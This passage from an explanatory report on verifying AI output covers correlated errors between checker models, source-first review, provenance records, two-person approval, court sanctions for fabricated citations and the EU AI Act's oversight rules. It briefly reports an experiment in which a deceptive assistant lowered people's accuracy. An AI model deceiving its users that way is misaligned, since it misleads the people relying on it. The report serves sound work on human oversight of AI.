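Sigloch and Benzmüller also measured how long one expert took to complete three reports with the system and three without. Writing time fell by half and document research by a third, but the final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%. An employer who counted only the writing would overestimate the saving and might not allow enough time for the review. Six reports from one expert are a very small sample, and the researchers did not test whether the expert became more inclined to accept the system's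 errors.

### Why a second model may share the first one's errors

A company could use a second model to check the first. Suppose 5% of the first model's claims are wrong. If the checker misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of all claims are errors that pass the check. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the first model and misses 60% of the errors, 3% of all claims are errors that pass. A vendor that tested the checker on other models' errors might truthfully advertise a 10% miss rate, even though the checker misses 60% of the errors made by the customer's model.

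Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that graded another's answers also marked wrong ones as correct when it made the same mistake itself.

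Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they calculate an effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the models' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and ten models count as ten. One panel used five small open models with two prompt styles each, for a total of ten judges. Its ρ was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so the three models counted as about 1.4 independent ones. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

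The three models were still very accurate, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of eleven frontier and small models made errors that were less correlated, but its majority vote was right slightly less often, at 91.5%. Replacing a strong checker with a weak one just to get different errors can therefore make the result worse. These models were choosing the better of two responses, so their errors may be correlated differently when they check facts.

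Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The best ordinary model's wrong citations fell by half when its choices were accepted only if a decision model agreed, but people have to look up the cases where the two disagree. The most cautious decision model picked a ruling in only 30% of the passages where none was right, but it also rejected all the options in 26% of those where one was right. The ordinary models did that less than 8% of the time.

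The two kinds of model still share some weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that their errors were correlated when they graded work against a set of criteria. A checker is also limited by the evidence it receives, since no model can find the new administrator account in a summary that omits it.

### Starting from the source

People usually check an answer by looking for each claim in the source, as the colleague did with the six-line summary. To find omissions, they have to start from the source and check whether the answer includes what matters. Before reading the summary, the duty manager could list the events that would rule out reconnecting the server, such as new accounts, copied files or commands to the pumps. The manager would then search the logs for each one and compare the results with the summary. A search for new accounts would take seconds and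 return the entry at 02:21.

This method requires someone who knows what to look for, and it can still miss an event that nobody listed. For a decision as serious as reconnecting pump controls, somebody should also read the relevant logs in full. That takes much longer, so the summary saves less time. Software can reduce the work by pointing out likely gaps. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies this approach to summaries of sworn testimony, showing reviewers both omissions and unsupported claims.

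Checking the original can also protect people from false statements. In the video experiment by Møller and colleagues, the deceptive assistant reduced accuracy much less among people who had watched the relevant part, although careful people may be more likely to watch.

Cues that prompt people to check AI answers, such as reliability ratings, links and visible contradictions, have had mixed results in experiments. They are most useful when they lead people to evidence that shows whether an answer is right.

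### Provenance and a second person

Whoever checks an answer should record what they checked, so that later readers don't assume they checked more. In the water company's supplier register, "ISO 27001: current" could become "ISO 27001: current according to Norvane's brochure, summarised by a model, not confirmed with the certifier". The longer entry takes perhaps a minute to write, and the next engineer can see from it what still needs checking.

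An organisation can require a second person to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as boarding a ship, deleting a server's logs or giving a supplier access to pump controls. If each person misses 30% of errors and they work independently, only 9% of errors get past both. If the second person trusts the first one's signature instead of checking, 30% still get through.

Adding a second person may not automatically reduce errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulator. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automated aid failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported problems. Both crew members were watching the same aid, as two managers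 might read the same summary.

Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* describes a federal case in Kansas in which one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three others signed AI-generated documents without checking them. The judge fined the four a total of $12,000. A second reviewer is more likely to catch an error if they receive the original documents and reach their own conclusion before seeing the model's answer or their colleague's opinion. This second review takes almost as long as the first, so it is easier to justify for a few irreversible decisions than for every routine report.

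### Legal duties to verify

Courts have made lawyers responsible for checking their filings. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each over filings with more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact. According to Straight Arrow News, the court wrote that no filing should contain a citation, from any source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) notes that the American Bar Association's guidance also tells lawyers to verify all AI output. Demir reports that California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that people who sign filings declare that their citations, quotations and accounts of rulings are not fabricated.

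"Read and verified" is a stricter standard than checking that a case exists, because a lawyer who reads the decision can also find a false quotation or a misstated ruling. Reading every cited case may not reveal one that the model left out, such as a later decision that went the other way, so the lawyer has to search for omitted cases separately.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

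The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Organisations can confirm the dates in the Act's current text. The Act does not treat every professional use as high-risk. Software used as a safety component in a water supply could qualify, whereas a chatbot that drafts supplier assessments probably would not.

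Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since flawed advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

### Whether responsibility improves checking

Holding people responsible should encourage checking if those who skip a check bear more of the resulting loss. In the earlier example, the analyst expected to bear only a tenth of the harm from a bad assessment, so a $200 check did not seem worthwhile. If the analyst expected to bear a quarter of it, their expected loss would rise from $100 to $250, which is more than the cost of the check.

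Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that volunteers in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors if they were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But the volunteers had the instruments in front of them, so checking took little more than attention. Responsibility may help less when the evidence is expensive, secret or held by another department.

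Court records don't establish whether sanctions reduce invented citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson identified more than 1,000 filings with such citations and argue that sanctions have not stopped the growth. But lawyers and the public were also using AI more, so there might have been even more false filings without fines. The number of recorded cases has fallen recently, but nobody has established why.

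Liu and colleagues point out that people who represent themselves in court often can't afford the commercial databases that lawyers use to check a case, so a fine gives them a reason to verify a citation but not the means. In Canada, a free public database covers judgments from all the country's courts, so checking whether a case exists may take only a simple search. Similarly, having to sign the register entry gives the water company's analyst a reason to confirm Norvane's certificate, but the company also has to let the approval wait until the certifier replies.
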